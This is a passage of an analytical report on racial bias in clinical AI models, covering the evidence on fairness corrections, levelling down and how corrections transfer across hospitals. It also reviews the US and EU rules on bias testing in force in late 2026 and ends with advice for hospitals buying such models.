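Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that correcting a model for fairness can make care worse. They explain that most fairness methods look for the most accurate model that treats groups equally on some measure. Changing decisions the model is unsure about loses the least accuracy, since many of those are wrong anyway. The method therefore switches some borderline patients in the worse-off group to "high risk" and some in the better-off group to "low risk". Only the switches to "high risk" help the group the correction was meant for.

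Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the fairness methods improved results for the disadvantaged group and worsened them for the other. The examples predicted income and credit risk and compared men with women, so they show how the methods work but not how often the methods harm patients. The paper also cites a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues in which most fairness methods lowered average sensitivity in every group.

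Developers can easily miss when a correction closes a gap by making results worse for one group, because papers often report only the gap. A gap that shrinks from 10 points to zero looks the same whether one group gained 10 points or the other lost them.

The best evidence from health records comes from Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*. They trained neural networks to predict outcomes such as death in the hospital, a long stay, or readmission within 30 days. Their data came from Stanford's hospitals, a Boston hospital's intensive care units, and an Optum database of insurance claims. For each of 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic, they tried six versions of the penalty R and ten values of λ.

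Penalties that compared patients with the same outcome nearly always made predictions worse in every group, and larger penalties made them worse still. Penalties for independence had more varied effects. In the Stanford readmission model, one of them raised the AUC for Black patients, the group with the lowest AUC, from 0.66 to 0.69. But the test data included only about 45 Black patients who were readmitted, so the increase could easily be due to chance. In another case, a strong penalty slightly widened the gap it was supposed to close.

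This is a serious warning about fairness penalties, but the evidence on race is narrow. Only three of the 25 combinations, all from Stanford, counted Black patients separately. The Optum data did not include race, and the Boston analysis compared only "White" with "Other". Pfohl and colleagues also note that a penalty may reduce accuracy more than a firm limit on the gap would, but they did not test such a limit.

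### How to avoid it

A developer can forbid harm directly. The rule is that for every group g,

error rate of g after the correction ≤ error rate of g before it

In the screening example, if this rule covers only missed cancers, it forbids raising group A's threshold but allows lowering group B's. If it also covers false alarms, it forbids every option in the table, so the developer would need a more accurate model. The rule can also block reasonable changes when places are limited. A care program with 100 places can't admit a sicker Black patient without turning someone else away. This isn't levelling down, because one patient gains the place that the other loses.

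Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum standards instead. The developer sets a floor, such as 85% sensitivity in every group, and then looks for the most accurate model that meets it. Lowering group A's sensitivity doesn't help group B reach the floor, so the developer has no reason to lower it just to make the groups equal. In the example, the hospital would lower group B's threshold until it found five more cancers, which would also cause 50 more false alarms. Group A's sensitivity could stay at 90%.

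A floor still allows a gap between groups, and someone has to decide how high to set the floor. It also usually reduces accuracy more than ordinary methods that reach the same level of equality. Mittelstadt and colleagues demonstrated floors on income data and reported results for the data they had used to choose the thresholds, because results on new data were noisier. A hospital would face the same noise. If a model finds 85 of 100 sick patients, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 91%, so a hospital that needs to be confident of 85% must require a higher result in testing or test many more patients.

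The developer can also collect more data from the group with the highest error. Before paying for that, they can train the model on a quarter, half and then all of the group's existing records. If the error is still falling when all the records are used, more patients will probably help. If it has leveled off, the problem may be the labels, the sensor or missing information about the patients, and more of the same data won't fix it.

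Levelling down may occasionally be justified as a temporary measure. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could withhold a model that works well for only one group, to pressure the company to improve it. In medicine, the delay also harms patients in the better-served group if they would have benefited from the model in the meantime.

### Whether a correction survives a move

Hospitals often buy models that were trained and corrected elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of how such models perform in a new setting, reported in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using ordinary training, resampling, worst-group training and several other methods. One of these, adversarial training, trains a second model to predict a patient's group from the first model's features,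 and trains the first model to make that prediction harder.

The corrections worked well on new patients from the same Boston data. For example, the miss rates of ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80 or over. Worst-group and adversarial training could close that gap with little change in overall AUC.

The corrections had other drawbacks. Among models used to identify scans with no disease, those with more equal error rates tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups, including racial groups. The fairness theorems predict this conflict. A hospital that checked only error rates and AUC wouldn't notice the differences in calibration.

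The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals. They checked whether the models that were fairest in Boston were also fairest elsewhere, for 16 combinations of a finding and a patient characteristic, such as fluid around the lungs paired with age.

| Relationship between fairness in Boston and elsewhere | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Fairer models in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere | 5 |
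| Weak positive relationship | 3 |
| Stronger positive relationship | 8 |

A correction can fail to transfer because moving to a new hospital changes the model's error rate more for one group than for another. In one case, a model trained at Stanford wrongly classified sick men and women as healthy at almost the same rate. When the same model was used on the Boston X-rays, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which created a gap of 3.2 points.

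Yang and colleagues also looked for a better way to choose a model before moving it to a new hospital. Choosing the model whose features revealed the least about patients' groups worked better on average than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. But only one of the five outside datasets, Stanford's, recorded race, so at most 8 of the 42 tests behind this finding involved race, and the rest involved age and sex. Relying on this rule for racial gaps would be risky without testing the model at the new hospital.

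A model's overall accuracy can also fall when it is used at a new site. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly clear) on outside data. Refitting a model on local data can recover some of the lost accuracy. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a model for predicting heavy bleeding after childbirth whose AUC fell to 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries at a new site, then rose to 0.75 after refitting there. A hospital that refits a model should measure the racial gaps again, because they may have changed.

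### The August 2026 claim of a correction without a cost

A new training method narrows gaps in missed diagnoses between groups of patients without making the model less accurate overall, according to Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026). The article describes a paper in npj Digital Medicine by four researchers in Sydney. An earlier version of the paper, Zhang, Dunn and colleagues' *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification* (2025), gives the same main results and explains the method.

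The model compares an image with written descriptions of the possible diagnoses. For each patient, the researchers calculate

certainty = match with the correct description − best match with a wrong one

A certainty near zero means that a small change in the image could change the diagnosis. The method adds a penalty, λR, to the training loss, where R measures how much the distribution of certainty differs between groups. The model needs patients' age, sex or race during training but not when doctors use it.

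The gap in the next table is the difference in sensitivity between groups, in percentage points.

| Task | Groups | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, new method | AUC, ordinary training | AUC, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Six, by age and sex | 50 | 26 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Glaucoma | Eight, by age, sex and race | 41 | 31 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The larger improvement was for skin lesions, but the researchers grouped those patients only by age and sex, so it is not evidence about racial bias. The glaucoma groups included race, but only as White or non-White. A model could therefore improve for Asian patients and get worse for Black patients without changing the results for the non-White group.

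The gaps also don't show whether the method levelled down. If sensitivity for glaucoma was originally 90% in the best group and 49% in the worst, a gap of 31 points could mean the worst group rose to 59% or the best group fell to 80%. The penalty doesn't distinguish between these outcomes because it measures only the difference between groups. A higher AUC is some evidence against levelling down, but not proof, because sensitivity also depends on the threshold. Readers need the sensitivity for each group before and after the correction.

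Some of the numbers are also imprecise. The glaucoma test set had 2,032 images, so chance could explain a difference of 0.01 in AUC. The researchers required at least 100 images per group. A group that small would have only about 20 images in the test set, and fewer with the disease, so one more missed case could lower its sensitivity by several points.

The claim that the method disproves a trade-off between fairness and accuracy is too strong. A developer can improve both at once if the first model wasn't the best one available, and the trade-off appears only when no such improvements remain. In *Fair-MoE*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) had already reported gains in both on the same glaucoma collection.

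A simpler method can do well on the same kind of data. *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* (2025) tested a general image-and-text model by giving it eight example cases before each new one, without retraining it. Randomly chosen examples cut the racial gap from 11.3 to 5.6 points and left accuracy at about 65%. The paper's own method for choosing examples was slightly more accurate, at 66.4%, and had the smallest average gap across sex, race and ethnicity. But its racial gap was larger, at 7.1 points. A developer who wants to reduce racial bias should therefore compare a new method with simple alternatives and check the result for race separately.

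The Sydney method is promising enough to test further, but the evidence so far comes from stored images. Yesil Science notes that large gaps remain and that an AUC of 0.72 is modest for screening.

### Whether patients do better

None of these retraining studies followed patients to see whether a corrected model improved their care. Yang and colleagues warn that deploying a fair model doesn't guarantee equitable outcomes. A better score helps only if it changes what a doctor does, the patient can get the recommended care, and that care works. The Camden trial shows that the care can fail even when a program reaches very sick people.

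The repaired version of the 2019 care-management software has the same limitation, because the researchers reported tests of it only on the developer's records.

The clearest evidence of a change in care comes from kidney transplants. The transplant rate for Black candidates rose after the network ordered hospitals to restore lost waiting time. But that policy corrected a formula and its past effects, and didn't involve retraining a model. The study measured how many people got a transplant, not how long they lived.

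Researchers could test a corrected model directly by randomly assigning clinics to use the old or the new version, then comparing missed diagnoses, unnecessary tests and patients' health within each racial group. To reliably detect an increase in sensitivity from 80% to 90% among Black patients, they would need about 200 Black patients with the disease in each half of the trial. If 2% of the people screened have the disease, that means screening about 20,000 Black patients in total, and more if patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results. To find the cases the model missed, the researchers would also have to follow the patients it cleared.

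## Who must test for bias, and with what data

Testing a model for bias takes money, enough patients and reliable records of their race. In the United States, civil rights law puts the duty to look for bias mainly on the hospitals, doctors and insurers that use a model, not on the company that built it. During 2025 and 2026, the federal government repealed several rules that supported this duty. The table shows the status of the main rules at the start of December 2026.

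| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 rule on decision tools | Health care providers and insurers that receive federal money | Reasonable efforts to find risky tools and reduce the risk | In force |
| Disclosure rule for predictive tools | Developers of certified health record software | 31 facts about each tool | Repeal takes effect around the end of December |
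| Title VI rules on unintended racial effects | Organizations that HHS funds | No practices with a discriminatory effect | HHS repealed them in July 2026 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Providers and insurers in Colorado | Steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination | On hold as of April 2026 |

The FDA also advises manufacturers on matters such as testing oximeters on dark skin, but its guidance isn't binding.

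### The duty on hospitals and insurers

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. The ban covers any provider that takes Medicare payments, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule applying the ban to "patient care decision support tools".

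The term covers flowcharts, equations and calculators as well as AI, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, so it includes both kidney formulas and neural networks. It also covers the software that insurers use to decide whether a treatment is necessary. In a 2025 survey across 16 states, 84% of health insurers reported using AI or machine learning for such decisions, fraud detection or other purposes, according to KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026).

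The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires these organizations to make "reasonable efforts" to identify the tools they use whose inputs measure race or another protected characteristic. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from using each one. The provision took effect on May 1, 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025).

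The civil rights office at HHS says in a letter that the rule doesn't prescribe particular steps for finding these risks. A hospital could send its vendor a short questionnaire or run a full audit, but can't easily know in advance which would satisfy an investigator.

The duty to search also depends on a tool's inputs, which leaves a gap. The 2019 care-management software didn't use race, but it did use age and sex, so a hospital would have to identify it. Read literally, the rule would also require the hospital to reduce any risk of discrimination from it, including by race. A model that takes only a chest X-ray has no such input, so a hospital probably has no specific duty to identify it or reduce its risk, even if it misses more disease in Black patients. The general ban on discrimination still applies. DLA Piper similarly observed that the rule doesn't directly address implicit bias.

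In October 2025, in a case led by Tennessee, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concern gender identity. In a June notice, HHS (2026) confirmed that the other provisions, including the one on decision tools, remain in force.

It is less clear how actively HHS enforces that provision. The department still brings cases under Section 1557. In September, for example, HHS (2026) found that Duke University's medical school had violated the law, but the case was about student admissions, not algorithms.

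### What developers had to disclose

A hospital can't easily find a race term in a product if the vendor doesn't reveal the inputs. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that certifies health record software, addressed this in a January 2024 rule. The rule revised the certification criteria to cover "decision support interventions", which include tools that predict a patient's risk (ONC, 2024).

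From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to show users 31 facts about the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built and funded it, its intended patients, training data, known limits and performance. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programs, so developers have a strong reason to seek it. But the rule applied only to tools supplied as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. A hospital that bought a risk score separately had no right to the 31 facts.

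ONC repealed these AI disclosure requirements on October 26, 2026, as part of a wider rule called HTI-5. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reported expected savings of $1.55 billion from the whole rule, not just from ending the disclosures. ONC had first proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria but dropped only 14. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, described this as a significant retreat, but ONC still repealed the AI disclosures. Most of HTI-5 takes effect on December 27, 60 days after its publication on October 28, and a few parts take effect on January 1, 2027, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026).

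When ONC proposed the repeal, it argued that nobody had demonstrated the disclosures' clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. That may be true, but the requirement had been in effect for less than a year, which left little time to demonstrate it. Clinical usefulness is also a narrow test. The person who decides whether the hospital should buy the tool has good reason to read a list of 31 facts about it, even if a busy doctor may never open it.

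After the repeal, hospitals must still make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, but this federal program will no longer require vendors to tell them whether a tool does.

### Racial gaps that nobody intended

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination in programs that receive federal money. HHS's Title VI regulations used to cover both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms one racial group more than another. The cost label in the 2019 software is a good example of disparate impact, because the developer left race out and apparently chose cost for convenience.

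On July 23, 2026, HHS ended liability for disparate impact under Title VI. Its civil rights office now pursues only intentional discrimination, although it will consider statistical gaps along with other evidence of intent. The Justice Department had made a similar change in December 2025, arguing in the Federal Register (2025) that banning unintended effects went beyond the statute and raised constitutional concerns. Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* objects that the disparate-impact test was one of the two legal pillars of Title VI.

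Patients can't replace government enforcement with their own lawsuits, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals have no right to bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* concludes that people with such claims now have effectively no recourse under that law.

HHS changed only its Title VI regulations, so the Section 1557 rule on decision tools stands. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI. A hospital could therefore argue that Section 1557, like Title VI, covers only intentional discrimination. If so, using a tool trained on a badly chosen label might not violate it.

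Some states' antidiscrimination laws still cover disparate impact, according to the National Law Review. Colorado went further in 2024 with a law requiring health care providers and insurers to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. KFF reported in April 2026 that legal challenges had delayed the law.

The federal government is also trying to discourage such laws. A December 2025 executive order led the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The order directed the Commerce Department to restrict some broadband grants for states whose AI laws it considers "onerous".

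### Whether a hospital can use race to fix a gap

A hospital that looks for racial gaps may find one that it can't legally close in the most direct way. In the earlier cancer screening example, lowering the threshold for group B alone closed a ten-point gap in sensitivity and found ten more cancers, but also caused 100 more false alarms. If the groups are racial, two patients with the same score then get different care because of their race.

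That is intentional different treatment, which Title VI still bans. Until July 2026, HHS's regulations allowed organizations to give race special consideration to reach groups that a program was not serving adequately. LeadingAge lists this permission among the provisions HHS removed. Paula Stannard, who directs the civil rights office, said HHS would not pressure hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic".

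None of this settles whether race-specific thresholds are illegal. Neither HHS's announcement nor LeadingAge's summary mentions clinical thresholds, and a hospital could argue that a threshold correcting a known measurement error treats patients more equally. Jain and colleagues reported that in 2021 an organization replying to a federal request for comments listed separate thresholds as one way to reduce bias. A hospital's lawyers would probably be more cautious about them in 2026.

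The hospital could instead lower the threshold for everyone. In the example, this might find five more cancers in group A and ten more in group B, but cause 100 more false alarms in each group. The gap would shrink from ten points to five. There would be 200 extra false alarms for 15 more cancers found, compared with 100 for ten, and half of the 200 would be in group A, where the model already worked well.

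Other remedies don't require a patient's race when a doctor uses the score. A developer can replace a faulty sensor, collect more data from the group with worse results, or choose a better label, as in the 2019 experiments. These remedies are legally safer, and a better label or sensor also fixes the cause of the error.

The current rules may also discourage hospitals from testing for bias. If a hospital measures a gap and does nothing, an investigator could cite its findings as evidence of intent, although knowing about a gap isn't the same as intending it. Hospitals can avoid creating that evidence by never testing. The Section 1557 duty gives them a reason to test, but only if HHS enforces it.

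### What happens when Medicare stops recording race

In July 2025, Medicare officials stopped collecting race and ethnicity on several federal forms, including one that dialysis centers fill out when a patient starts treatment for kidney failure. Medicare had used the information to rate the centers on patient deaths.

Ratings of this kind compare the deaths at a center with the number that a formula predicts for its patients:

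ratio = actual deaths / expected deaths

A ratio above 1 means that more patients died than expected. If 20 patients die at a center where the formula predicts 18 deaths, the ratio is 1.11 and the center looks worse than average. If Medicare then removes race from the formula and the prediction rises to 20, the ratio falls to 1.00 and the center looks average, even though its care hasn't changed.

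In November 2026, researchers led by Kalli Koukounas Green at Brown University published a simulation of this change in JAMA Internal Medicine. They used 2017–2020 data from 6,895 dialysis centers to calculate each center's rating with and without race and ethnicity.

| Centers | Change after removing race and ethnicity |
|---|---|
| Highest proportions of Black patients | 27% moved to a better category |
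| Most socially disadvantaged patients | Nearly 22% improved |
| Fewer disadvantaged patients | About 15% got worse |

With race included, centers that served more disadvantaged patients generally had worse ratings than other centers. Without it, that gap nearly disappeared.

The results suggest that the old formula predicted fewer deaths for Black dialysis patients than for otherwise similar patients. Removing race therefore raises the number of expected deaths at centers with many Black patients. Surgeons feared the opposite effect from race-free models, because in their example Black patients had a higher risk of dying.

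The better ratings could be misleading. If Black dialysis patients usually live longer for reasons unrelated to their center, a center where they die at the average rate may be giving poor care. The old formula would have flagged such a center, but the new one might not. Green warned that patients could choose a center without knowing that its rating improved only because the model changed.

The study can't show how much the published ratings will change, because it is not yet clear how Medicare will calculate them without the missing data. It does show that removing race from a formula can hide a gap as well as correct one. The researchers could discover this only because the older records included race. Anyone repeating the study on new patients will need to get that information from another source.

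### The European approach

In the European Union, privacy law forbids organizations from processing data on racial or ethnic origin, with some exceptions. This makes it hard for a developer to compare a model's results by race. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds an exception for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in many medical devices.

Article 10 of the Act lets a developer use such sensitive data only when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and when other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, would not be good enough. The developer must limit who can see the data, can't pass it to other organizations, and must delete it after correcting the bias.

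Under the Act's original timetable, the high-risk rules would apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028. On either timetable, makers of AI medical devices did not yet have to follow these rules in December 2026.

### What a hospital can demand from a vendor

As federal disclosure rules disappear, American hospitals will have to rely more on their contracts. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, provides a checklist to use before a purchase, sample contract clauses, and criteria for deciding whether a model should keep race as an input. A hospital could also copy the 31 disclosures into its contracts. The evidence on how models fail suggests some more specific demands:

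- The vendor should state exactly which recorded outcome the model predicts. This question alone would have revealed the cost label in the 2019 software.
- If race or ethnicity is an input, the vendor should supply results with and without it. One technology company made a similar suggestion to the federal agency in 2021.
- The vendor should report error rates and calibration for each racial group, at the threshold the hospital will use, with the number of patients behind each figure.
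- The hospital should be able to test the model on its own patients before paying for it, and to share the results with other hospitals.
- The vendor should give notice of every update and repeat the tests by race, because an update can create a new gap.

A large health system can refuse to buy from a vendor that rejects these terms, but a small hospital has less bargaining power and may have no staff who can run the tests.

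A small hospital may also have too few patients to test a model for bias. Walston and colleagues estimate that an audit needs about 139 patients with the disease in each racial group. Suppose the hospital uses a model on 3,000 patients a year, of whom 12% are Black, and 10% of patients have the disease. It would see about 36 Black patients with the disease each year, so it would need almost four years to collect enough for a single estimate. The vendor would probably have changed the model by then.

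Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that mainly serve poor patients. Hospitals can also pool their results. Ten hospitals of this size that used the same model at the same threshold would have enough Black patients in about five months. They would need to record race and confirm diagnoses in the same way, and the pooled average could still hide a problem at one hospital.
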